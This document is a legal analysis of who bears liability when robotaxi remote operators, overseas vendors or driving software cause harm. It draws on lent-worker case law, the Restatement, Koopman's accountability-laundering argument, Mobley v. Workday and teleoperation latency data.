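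A person suing over a single crash doesn't need a rate, but one would matter to a claimant who argued that Tesla was careless to let anyone drive this way. Tesla told the senator that it logs every remote action, so that claimant could demand the records in the lawsuit.

### The monitor who was hurt

Of the five crashes, only the fence crash injured anyone. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the safety monitor had minor injuries and did not need to be hospitalized.

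A monitor who works for Tesla has different rights from a stranger on the sidewalk. Like the longshore law, state workers' compensation laws usually give injured employees fixed benefits in place of a negligence suit, and they also protect a careless coworker from being sued. Texas is unusual in letting private employers choose whether to join the system. If Tesla had joined, the monitor gets the benefits and has no negligence claim. If it had not, the monitor may sue Tesla for the operator's carelessness.

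An employer that stays out of workers' compensation also loses its best defenses under Texas law, including the old fellow-servant rule, the source of the longshoreman's difficulty in *Anderson*, and the employee's own carelessness. Losing the carelessness defense could matter here, because Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel, and in an ordinary suit Tesla's lawyers would ask why the monitor did not brake. Neither Tesla's account of the crash nor the news coverage establishes whether Tesla had joined the workers' compensation system or whether it employed the monitor directly. If a staffing firm supplied the monitor, Tesla might argue that it had borrowed the worker and deserved an employer's protection, as borrowing employers do in the Fifth Circuit.

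### An operator on a vendor's payroll

Aurora's remote operators are company employees who receive bonuses and equity, Interiano wrote. Waymo's arrangement in the Philippines is less clear. Waymo told the senator in its letter that it oversees operators there "through vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision". It did not name the vendors or say who hires and pays the operators. The discussion below assumes that the vendors do, as is normal in such arrangements.

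The letter describes in detail who controls the work. Operators must pass a certification test for each type of request, and their accounts open only the tools they are certified to use. They use company devices and may not bring their own phones onto the floor. Waymo's program measures them on correctness and handling time, coaches them monthly and retrains them every six months. An operator who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must complete remedial training before returning to live work.

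If such an operator wrongly approves a path and the car hits a pedestrian in Phoenix, the lent-worker tests from the dock and delivery-van cases do not all lead to the same result on who is liable.

| Test | Facts that count | Who probably answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the careless act (*Mersey Docks*, *Hawley*) | Waymo sets the training, the tools and the requests each operator may handle | Waymo, if the vendor can carry the heavy burden of proof |
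| Whose work it was (*Anderson*) | The work serves Waymo's cars, but the vendor may have contracted to do it | Depends on the contract |
| Surrender of command (*Charles*) | The vendor and Waymo supervise together | Vendor |
| The nine questions (*Ruiz*) | Waymo's work, tools and sites; the vendor's payroll | Waymo, on balance |
| Both employers (§ 226, *Viasystems*) | Each could have corrected the operator or taken the operator off the job | Both |
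| British test since 2012 | The operators are part of Waymo's service, and Waymo controls how they do the job | Vendor, and probably Waymo too |

The nightclub case is the closest match. Like Luminar's doorman, a remote operator follows the borrower's rules and has no special skill that the borrower must leave the lender to control. An answer given in a few seconds is too quick for anyone to supervise, but Waymo would have exercised its authority beforehand, in the training.

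Under *Anderson*, the answer depends on the agreement between Waymo and the vendor, which nobody outside the companies has seen. If the vendor agreed to supply people and put them at Waymo's disposal, they became Waymo's employees for the job. If it agreed to handle a certain volume of requests through its own staff, they remained the vendor's employees, just as the winchman remained Standard Oil's. Outsourcing firms generally describe what they sell as a service, which favors the second reading, but Waymo's supervision favors the first.

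Under Cardozo's rule in *Charles*, an employer that lends out a worker does not surrender command merely by sharing it. Waymo's letter comes close to describing shared command, since supervisors, apparently the vendors', give operators real-time support and check quality together with Waymo's program managers. A court that followed *Charles* strictly, and allowed only one employer, would therefore leave the pedestrian with a claim against a company in the Philippines. Cardozo's presumption suited a local trucker who owned the van and had hired the driver, but it works badly when the lender is abroad and the borrower has written the training manual.

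Most of the Fifth Circuit's questions point toward Waymo. The operator does Waymo's work with Waymo's tools, at sites Waymo says it operates, under a long-term arrangement. But the vendor employs the operator and presumably pays the wages. Waymo may not be able to dismiss the operator from the vendor, but it can end the operator's work for Waymo by withholding certification, and the Fifth Circuit has usually treated that sort of power as enough.

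Dual liability suits the facts best. Either company could have noticed that an operator was rushing and taken them off duty, so both could have prevented the accident, which is what Lord Justice May looked for in *Viasystems*. An operator who answers questions from one company's cars all day, on that company's equipment, also looks like part of both businesses, the test Lord Justice Rix preferred. California, where Waymo runs many of its cars, has allowed both employers to be liable since *Marsh*. A victim in a state that still allows only one employer to be liable would be worse off for a reason unrelated to the accident.

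### What the contract can and cannot change

Waymo and its vendors have surely agreed in writing on who bears the loss. As in the crane case, that agreement would not bind the pedestrian, and as in the nightclub case, a promise to reimburse could fail if the company that made it became insolvent.

The contract still counts as evidence. If it forbade Waymo to instruct individual operators, Waymo could argue that it bought a result and had no say over how the vendor produced it. A claimant's lawyer would then cite the phrase about direct supervision, because American courts generally let claimants use a company's own statements against it. Firmer assurances to regulators that a company supervises its contractors therefore make it harder for the company to deny in court that it controls them.

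Waymo might be liable even if the operator were entirely the vendor's employee. Under Section 428 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that needs a public permit for a dangerous activity often cannot hand off responsibility for doing it carefully. California's Supreme Court applied this rule to a licensed trucking company in *Eli v. Murphy* (1952), although an independent contractor had been driving the truck. Waymo carries passengers in California under state permits, and a court that extended the rule to it would not need to decide whose employee the operator was. Waymo would reply that the permitted activity is driving, which a remote adviser does not do, so the outcome would again depend on what the adviser does.

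### Suing a company in the Philippines

If the vendor alone is liable, an American court can hear the case only when the vendor deliberately directed its activities at the state. Answering questions all day from cars in Phoenix seems to meet that test, but a vendor might argue that it dealt only with Waymo and had no say in where Waymo sent its cars.

A claimant who wins in Arizona would still have to bring a new action in the Philippines to collect from the vendor. In that action the American judgment is presumptive evidence of the debt, but the vendor may challenge it for lack of jurisdiction, lack of notice, fraud or a clear mistake of law or fact. If Philippine law governed the accident itself, the vendor would have another defense. The Philippine Civil Code lets an employer escape liability for an employee's carelessness by proving that it took proper care in choosing and supervising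 the employee, a defense that American vicarious liability does not allow. American courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so this defense may never come up.

Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, considers the outcry over foreign operators overblown and defends remote assistance as sensible infrastructure, but concedes that working across borders makes accountability and oversight harder. An injured person mostly avoids this difficulty if Waymo is also liable, since Waymo has assets and permits in the United States.

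### An operator who only answers a question

The best-documented mistake by a remote adviser involved a school bus in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

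Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Nobody was hurt, so there is nothing to sue over, but the incident shows how a remote operator's wrong answer can cause a car that has stopped correctly to break the law beside a group of children. The NTSB released these findings in March 2026 as preliminary and did not determine the probable cause.

In an earlier case, in January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, according to Waymo. A moped rider, apparently reacting to the car, lost control, fell and slid. The moped did not touch the car, and nobody reported an injury. If the rider had broken a leg, any lawsuit would have centered on the operator's mistake.

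The moped case is one of the examples that Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, uses against the industry's position. His argument is a thought experiment about a shuttle that follows a fixed path, so that the only driving decision is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. It starts with a person on board who works the pedals, misreads a red light and hits someone. Nearly everyone would hold that driver responsible. Koopman then changes one thing at a time:

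1. The driver moves to a remote center, with a video feed and the same pedals.
2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. The shuttle starts to handle the lights itself, while the driver watches and corrects it.
4. When the software is unsure of a light, it stops the shuttle and asks whether the light is green or red.
5. The driver stops watching and joins a call center, connecting only when a shuttle asks.
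6. After a crash, investigators discover that the "go" button only feeds a machine-learning system, which its makers have trained so that it practically always goes when someone presses the button.
7. The company changes the job title to "remote assistant" and announces that its assistants give advice and do not directly drive.

The last step involves no technical change. Koopman finds no point along the way at which the operator stops being responsible for a crash, other than the company announcing it. He concludes that anyone whose "advice" is very likely to change the vehicle's behavior in a way that affects safety is in a real sense a remote driver and owes other road users a duty of care.

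He calls the alternative laundering. He argues that companies would rather face product liability claims than negligence claims, because product liability claims are expensive and hard for victims to win. To avoid negligence claims, they need an account in which no person made a mistake, so they attribute the human's mistake to the software and call it a design problem.

A company can itself be negligent, and American claimants also sue manufacturers for careless design. Koopman, who notes that his essay is not a legal one, therefore overstates his point when he treats companies as immune to negligence suits over their machines. He reasons that negligence applies to people, not products. His account does capture the temptation to argue that a particular human error doesn't count.

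### The industry's reply

The companies say the software makes the decisions, because it can refuse an operator's suggestions. Waymo adds that an agent typically spends only seconds on a request before returning to a general pool. Nuro described its system as the vehicle's only driver and operator whenever it is in driverless mode. Miller likens the arrangement to air traffic control, and to a quiz contestant who phones a friend but remains responsible for the answer.

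The argument affects what the public learns. Senator Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had caused or contributed to. Motional replied that there had been none. Aurora said only that its specialists do not operate the vehicle. May Mobility said that its software implements the driving decisions and otherwise referred to NHTSA's crash data. Neither Aurora nor May Mobility answered the question, since bad advice can contribute to a crash even if no remote worker operates the vehicle. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, although such an incident had happened in Austin five weeks earlier.

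Koopman's sixth step, that a remote operator's "go" practically always means the car goes, is a factual claim, and its truth depends on what kind of request the car sent. The software's veto is a real check on a proposed path but a much weaker check on an answer about a bus's signals. In Austin, the car drove on after receiving such an answer.

### Advice, orders and the man with the whistle

An older distinction between information and orders might seem to help the companies. A robotaxi company could argue that its remote assistants are like the gangman in *Anderson*, whose whistle Justice Moody classified as information.

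But Moody was deciding who employed the winchman, not whether the gangman could escape liability for a careless signal. If the gangman had signaled while a man stood under the load, he would have been negligent himself, and the stevedore who employed him would have been vicariously liable to an injured stranger. The difference between giving orders and cooperating helps identify a worker's employer, but it does not protect someone whose bad information causes an injury.

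The same answer applies to Miller's comparison with air traffic control, since the crew and the controllers can both be responsible. A pilot has the last word on how to fly the plane, yet American courts have held the government liable for careless controllers. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), a federal appeals court held the airline liable for a crash in fog at New York's Idlewild airport, and held the government liable too because controllers had not told the crew that visibility had dropped.

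A remote assistant can be negligent as an assistant, so a negligence claim does not depend on whether Koopman is right about the word "driver". The word matters for traffic statutes, and perhaps for insurance.

### The duty that comes with offering help

Two rules in the Restatement (Second) of Torts closely fit a remote adviser. Under § 311, someone who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably relies on it, including harm to third persons whom the speaker should have expected to be put in danger. Under § 324A, someone who undertakes a service for another must perform it with reasonable care if they should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third persons. They are liable for harm caused by their carelessness if it increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim, or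 if the harm came from reliance on the service.

The school bus incident would have satisfied the first of the § 324A conditions, because the help made the situation more dangerous. The car had stopped, which was safe and lawful, and it moved off after receiving the wrong answer. The section also suits a vendor, which provides its service to Waymo and should know that pedestrians depend on it.

Section 311 fits less well because its drafters had a human listener in mind, and here a program acted on the answer. A court could treat the company as having relied on the answer through software it had designed to use such answers. If the operator works for that same company, it is harder to say that one party informed another, and the general duty not to create an unreasonable risk of physical harm would be simpler to apply.

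American courts have faced a similar problem with drivers who wave others through traffic, and they disagree on whether such a driver owes a duty to people hurt in the resulting collision. Courts that see no duty reason that a wave may mean only "I will wait for you". A remote operator cannot easily make that argument, because the car sent the operator a specific question that its software could not settle, and the company pays the operator to know the answer.

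### What the claimant would still have to prove

An operator can be wrong without being careless. With only a few seconds and a blurred picture, a careful person may have given the same answer, though one might also have refused to answer. If the tool offered only "yes" and "no", with no way to reply that the picture was unclear, the fault would lie more with whoever designed it.

A jury may learn more from the operator's working conditions than from the one mistaken answer. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks and a fatigue program. May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo and Motional measure both how quickly and how accurately their operators handle requests, and a claimant would argue that timing operators encourages guessing. In an abstract that appears in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (Solum, 2026), the law professor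 Matthew Wansley regards remote helpers as safety-critical whether they advise or steer, and lists fatigue and surges in requests among the risks they bring. A company that plans for neither fatigue nor surges can itself be negligent, whoever employs the operator.

Causation may be the hardest part. Waymo says its software settles the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so a wrong answer often changes nothing. The Austin car stopped on East Oltorf Street, sent a request, received a "No" and drove on, but it might have driven on without any answer. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its fleet's software because of a defect that could make cars pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall update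 had worked, since most of the incidents came after Waymo said it was complete. Only Waymo's logs could show whether the car was waiting for an answer.

If the logs showed that the operator's answer made no difference, or if the operator gave the right answer and the software then drove badly, the claim against the operator would fail. The vicarious claim against the employer would fail too, because vicarious liability requires a worker who did something wrong, and in both cases the only possible error left is the software's.

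## Can the software itself be treated as a lent worker?

If a remote operator correctly tells a robotaxi that the lane ahead is closed, and the car then changes lanes into a cyclist, a vicarious claim fails because no employee was careless. The same claim would easily succeed against the employer of a chauffeur who made that lane change. Some scholars would close this gap by treating the control software as the worker. Because one company often writes the software and another uses it, a court would then have to decide, as in the crane and delivery-van cases, which company the program was serving when it hurt someone.

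### Software as a servant

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues from American law that people build AI systems as instruments for their own benefit, so whoever controls one should answer for it as an employer answers for an employee under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). An AI system has no money of its own, so only the person behind it can compensate a victim, buy insurance or pay for better training.

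Lior also wants that person to think about how much to use the machine. Under negligence law, a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, whether its robots run for one hour a day or twenty. If it must pay for those accidents too, using the robots longer costs it more.

In Lior's view, software meets most of the Restatement's criteria for recognizing an employee, including control over the details of the work. The defense that the worker was pursuing private business does not apply, because a program has no private business and everything it does is part of its job.

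Identifying the master is harder. One approach, which Lior finds in Israel's agency statute, is to look for whoever sent the machine on the task that ended in harm. Lior prefers to look for whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the machine, which comes close to the right to control. If several parties fit, they would be jointly and severally liable. Lior's example is a security robot that runs over a small child in a mall parking lot. The mall owns the robot, chooses its route and can watch it from a distance, so the mall is the master. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is a master too.

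A designer who knows of a dangerous fault and does nothing about it is negligent, so the child's parents could sue on that ground without comparing anyone to a servant.

The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reached a similar conclusion in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). Under a principle the group called functional equivalence, a business should not escape liability by replacing a person with a machine. Finding 18 applies this principle to vicarious liability. A business that uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for the technology to the same extent as it would have been for the helper. In the group's example, a hospital has met every duty of care, but its AI-driven surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen and harms a patient. The group would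 hold the hospital liable.

The result depends on the country more than the example suggests, because finding 18 applies each country's existing rule for human helpers. Austrian tort law generally makes a principal liable only for a helper who is unfit or whom it knew to be dangerous. Under § 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the helper with care. A German hospital that had taken such care could use this defence, but the patient could still sue it for breach of the treatment contract, where German law does not allow the defence. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot normally has no contract with its operator to sue on.

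### A worker that cannot do wrong

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a worker's wrong. Carelessness is a legal wrong only if the careless person owed the victim a duty, and a program has no duties. Applied literally, the doctrine therefore makes nobody liable for the software, however badly it drives.

Lior would drop the requirement and, since nobody can sue the software, hold the master "primarily" liable, in its own right. Lior says the distinction between primary and vicarious liability makes no difference to the victim. It can matter to the master, though, which has no servant to recover the money from and whose insurance might cover only vicarious liability.

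Treating the software as an employee can also change when the company has to pay. If a child runs out from between parked cars too late for any driver to stop, a human driver's employer would owe nothing, because the driver did nothing wrong. A robotaxi company would owe compensation if liability did not require the software to have done anything wrong. Perhaps it should, and Lior also defends strict liability on grounds that do not depend on the analogy. But the company would then be worse off using software than employing a driver, and the comparison with employment cannot explain why.

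In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman propose that the law recognize a "computer driver" with the same duty of care to other road users as a human driver. If the computer driver did something that would be negligent in a person, the manufacturer would be liable. The program would not become a legal person or be sued. A jury would compare the car's conduct with what a careful human driver would have done, so the victim would not have to find the fault in the code. Because the manufacturer would answer for the computer driver, courts would not have to decide whose servant it was, although Widen and Koopman propose separate rules for transfers of control.

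In the Austin school bus incident, the comparison would be easy. A careful driver who had stopped for flashing red lights and extended stop arms would not have driven on just because someone on the phone said there was no school bus.

In 2018 a motorcyclist sued General Motors over a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. GM denied the negligence but admitted in its formal answer that the car had to use reasonable care. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether a car can have such a duty.

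### How good does the software have to be?

Courts know how to judge a human driver or surgeon, so a human standard is convenient while machines are about as good as people or worse. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies debated which standard should apply once machines are better, but did not settle the question. Its members were most convinced by using the human standard until the technology is better than people at preventing harm, and then comparing it with similar technology on the market.

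The experts illustrated this with a surgical robot. Suppose a surgeon would make a 10-centimeter cut and the best robots make a 5-centimeter one. A robot that cuts 20 centimeters has plainly failed, but one that cuts 8 has done better than the surgeon and worse than the best robots. For the 8-centimeter cut, they would ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as a court might ask whether it should have bought a better X-ray machine.

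That is an ordinary negligence question about the hospital, and a hospital that had chosen its robot carefully would win. Finding 18 was meant to help patients whose hospital had done nothing wrong. As robots improve, more accidents will fall into the 8-centimeter zone, where the finding no longer helps them.

The experts also left open how to tell when a machine performs better than people. A robotaxi might crash much less often than human drivers overall and still drive past a stopped school bus. If its overall record were the test, a court would compare it with other robotaxis instead of human drivers. If all of them had trouble with school buses, the company might not be liable for something a human driver would be ticketed for.

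Widen and Koopman's standard avoids this by judging each act separately. It punishes a company for mistakes on the road even if its cars save lives on balance. That is an obvious objection, but the same rule already applies to employers. A trucking firm whose drivers crash a fifth as often as everyone else's still pays for each careless crash, but it benefits by paying less often.

The human standard is too lenient when a machine could have prevented harm that no person could. If a car's sensors detected the child between the parked cars a second before a person would have, but the software failed to brake, comparing the software with a careful human driver excuses the company. The law professor Ryan Abbott, whose article *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) the experts cite, expects the standard to change eventually. He argues that once computers are reliably safer than people, courts should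 judge people by what a reasonable computer would do.

### A forklift with two masters

The ownership problem arises, for example, when developer D licenses control software for robotic forklifts to warehouse W and updates it every two weeks. W owns the forklifts, and its shift manager decides which pallets go where, sets the speed limit and marks aisles as closed. A forklift cuts a corner and breaks the leg of a visiting truck driver. A careful human would have swung wide, and the court assumes for the sake of argument that this counts as a wrong by the software.

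W and D divided command much as the parties did in *Charles*. W chose the destinations, like the express company, and D supplied the driving, like the trucker. Under Cardozo's rule, D stays liable because it never surrendered command of the driving. *Mersey Docks* supports the same result, since W could send the forklift down an aisle but could not tell it how to take a corner.

The presumption that the lender stays liable applies even more strongly to D than to the dock authority that lent its crane driver, because D trained the program from the start and can quickly change its behaviour. The authority could choose, train and dismiss its driver, but he had learned most of his habits elsewhere.

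If the forklift took the corner too fast but within the speed limit W had set, W also had authority over the careless act, much as the nightclub's manager had authority over the doorman's use of force. Courts that accept dual liability could then hold both companies liable.

Under *Anderson*, how D charges W might matter more than anything that happened in the warehouse. If D charges a license fee, it has supplied a program for W to use in W's own work, which suggests that W is the master. If D charges for each pallet moved, it looks more like Standard Oil, which sold the stevedore a hoisting service, and this suggests that D is the master.

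The Fifth Circuit's nine questions from *Ruiz* go less smoothly.

| Question | Answer for the forklift's software |
|---|---|
| Who controlled the worker and the work? | W chose the tasks; D determined how the forklift drove |
| Whose work was it? | W's |
| What had the two businesses agreed? | Whatever the license says |
| Did the worker accept the new situation? | No answer |
| Did the original employer end the relationship? | No; D still sends updates |
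| Who supplied the tools and the place? | W |
| Did the work last a considerable time? | Yes |
| Who could discharge the worker? | W can switch the software off; D may be able to end the license |
| Who paid the worker? | Nobody; W pays D |

The question about acceptance has no answer because there is no worker to accept anything. The control tests have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Courts often learn who is in charge from how a worker treats instructions, including which ones he may refuse. The winchman in *Anderson* had to obey his own boss, whatever the gangman signaled. The forklift's software executes W's task list and D's update in the same way, so its behavior doesn't show whether it is taking orders or cooperating.

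Timing is a bigger difficulty. Under the lent-worker cases, the responsible employer is the one who had authority over the act when it happened. When the forklift cut the corner, D's engineers may have been off duty, and W's manager could at most have pressed a stop button. A court could still call D the master, since an unused right to control counts. But D's only control was through choices about training and testing that it had made weeks or months before. A claim that D is vicariously liable for the program's bad cornering would then differ only in name from a claim that D made a bad program.

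Splitting the loss raises a similar problem. The equal split in *Viasystems* suited a case with no blame to compare, but here the court could compare conduct such as D's testing of tight corners and W's speed limit. If W had put off installing an update that fixed the cornering, most of the loss should probably fall on W, and the court could explain that result without a lent-worker test.

### Agency law and persons

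A more basic objection is that only a person can be a servant. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, agency arises when two persons agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The American Law Institute states in its comments that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the forklift's software is a tool, like the forklift itself.

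Lior quotes the definition and treats the missing consent as limiting the analogy without defeating it, because the aim is to find a human who will pay. Roman law offers some support. The Expert Group pointed out that it made owners liable for wrongs committed by slaves, whom it treated as property and not as persons. A legal system can therefore attach liability to acts without recognizing the actor as a person. For this reason, the experts saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, and Lior agrees that the machine itself should not be liable.

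In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a grieving customer about bereavement fares, without comparing the chatbot to a worker. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had been careless about its accuracy.

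### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American case that applies the word "agent" to a software vendor concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from the human-resources firm Workday. All of them turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

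Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had allegedly given it an employer's traditional job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let stand the claims that the software disproportionately screened out protected groups.

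The judge had asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. She thought that without agency liability, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She accepted that spreadsheets and email programs are not agents, since nobody delegates responsibility to them (See and Tyman, *Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she also worried that employers could otherwise hand all hiring and firing to outside tools and leave applicants with little recourse.

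The agent in the ruling is Workday, a company with assets and lawyers, although these remarks may sound as if the software were the agent. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California's discrimination law must depend on its customers' liability. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf.

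Control also works almost the opposite way in the lent-worker cases, where a borrower that controls the worker becomes liable. Judge Lin thought it mattered that Workday was allegedly not under its customers' tight control, because holding Workday liable would then add something beyond the customers' own liability.

Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that agency at common law requires the principal to have control, but an employer cannot inspect a vendor's secret scoring rules or supervise them in real time. Chang argues that the employer still keeps the right to control, even if it seldom uses it, because it can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions.

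The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was an agent. In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must opt into, after it met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* described as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which might include millions of applicants. Workday described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that each customer turns on and configures the features itself. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

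Even if Mobley won completely, it would do little for the truck driver in the warehouse. Discrimination statutes don't cover a broken leg, and a principal is normally vicariously liable for physical injuries only if the agent who caused them is an employee. Chang cites a federal appeals court that in 2020 contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the "much more significant and intrusive" control that makes an agent an employee. Chang thinks an unused right to control can meet the higher standard. But W's powers over D, such as ending the license or switching the software off, resemble a homeowner's powers over a roofing company, so W would not normally be liable for D's mistakes. The truck driver could sue D for its own carelessness in training or testing the software without relying on agency.

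## Who is responsible in the seconds around a handover?

The lent-worker tests depend on who had authority at the moment of the careless act. During a handover, that authority is passing between the software and the remote operator, and for a few seconds neither may be able to use it well. The software may have reached its limits while the operator, who now has the controls, is still working out what the cameras show. A court that considered only who had the controls at the moment of impact would often blame the operator for a danger the software had created.

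### Two seconds at ten miles an hour

Suppose a remote operator is driving a car at 10 mph, or about 4.5 meters per second, when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. The connection has a delay of a quarter of a second in each direction, and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the brake.

| Time | What happens | Distance the car has traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The pedestrian steps out | 0 m |
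| 0.25 s | The picture reaches the operator | 1.1 m |
| 1.75 s | The operator presses the brake | 7.8 m |
| 2 s | The command reaches the car | 8.9 m |

The car has covered about 9 meters and is only now starting to slow down. At 2 mph it would have covered less than 2 meters.

A driver sitting in the car, with the same reaction time, would have traveled 6.7 meters before braking, so the connection adds about 2.2 meters. Halving the connection delay would shorten the distance by 1.1 meters, while halving the speed would shorten it by 4.5. A claimant's lawyer should therefore find out how fast the car was moving, and whether it had stopped before the operator took over, before arguing about the quality of the network. The example leaves out video processing time and the vehicle's own reaction time, both of which *End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain*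 includes.

Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for operators in the Philippines and 150 for those in the United States. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200, and Zoox a worst case of 333. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator and 80 back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote operators drive. The senator's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no comparable threshold for remote assistance.

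These numbers are hard to compare. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) separates the delay between the camera and the operator's screen from the delay between the operator's command and the car's movement. A company that measured only the video delay would understate the total. Averages can also mislead, because earlier studies reviewed in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing. For a particular crash, the delay that matters is the one during the seconds around the handover.

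Engineers are trying to compensate for the delay. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested a display that shows where the car probably is now instead of where it was when the camera took the picture. They treated 150 milliseconds as a moderate delay, typical of 4G and 5G networks. Delays can be longer outside the laboratory. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and 300 from vehicle to operator in an experiment over an actual wireless network, close to Motional's figures.

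### How long a person needs

The 1.5 seconds in the example assumes an operator who is already watching the road. Someone who has just received a request to take over needs longer. Most of the research on this concerns people in the driver's seat of a car that drives itself until they have to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these drivers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees.

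An earlier analysis of 520 takeovers found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers gave a much lower average, 1.14 seconds. A minority of drivers take far longer than average, so a car designed around the average driver will leave some people without enough time. If the operator in the pedestrian example needed 2.72 seconds instead of 1.5, the car would travel more than 14 meters before it began to brake.

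A first input also doesn't show that the driver understands the situation. Many experimenters have given drivers seven seconds' warning, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of their surroundings after seven seconds. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. A longer warning isn't always better, because drivers who get a request very early may take it for a false alarm.

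Remote operators are at work and waiting for requests, so they are probably less distracted than a driver watching a film. But they have not seen the road leading up to the problem, and they cannot feel the car move.

### Four ways a handover can fail

**The request comes too late, or never.** In road tests of two production cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* found that the cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane, which is too late for hardly anyone to respond. American courts consider a sudden emergency when judging whether a person was careless. Under § 296 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, however, acting carefully in the emergency does not excuse whoever carelessly created it. A remote operator given half a second would therefore probably not be negligent, and the claim would have to be about how the company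 designed or tested the software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a late request may expose both the manufacturer and the human to liability, which is realistic because a claimant will normally sue both.

If the software never sends a request, a claimant can realistically blame only an operator whose job was to watch the car.

If an operator answers late because they were looking at a phone, and the request arrived in good time, this is ordinary negligence and the operator's employer pays the damages. If a power cut makes dozens of cars send requests at once and no operator is free, the operators have done nothing wrong. The claimant would then have to show that the company put too few people on shift, or that it let the cars keep moving while waiting for a response.

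If the connection drops, the remote operator can no longer steer or give advice, so the outcome depends on what the car does next. Several companies told the senator that a car that loses contact will put itself into a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. The senator's staff pointed out that this assumes the car can pull over safely without the help it had requested. Because the company chose that fallback and knew that mobile connections fail, it would have difficulty presenting the failure as bad luck.

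The network provider is a less promising defendant. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), New York's highest court refused to let a tenant who fell on dark stairs during a blackout sue the electricity company, because the landlord, not the tenant, bought the electricity for the stairs. A pedestrian hit by a car whose video link froze would have the same problem suing the mobile carrier.

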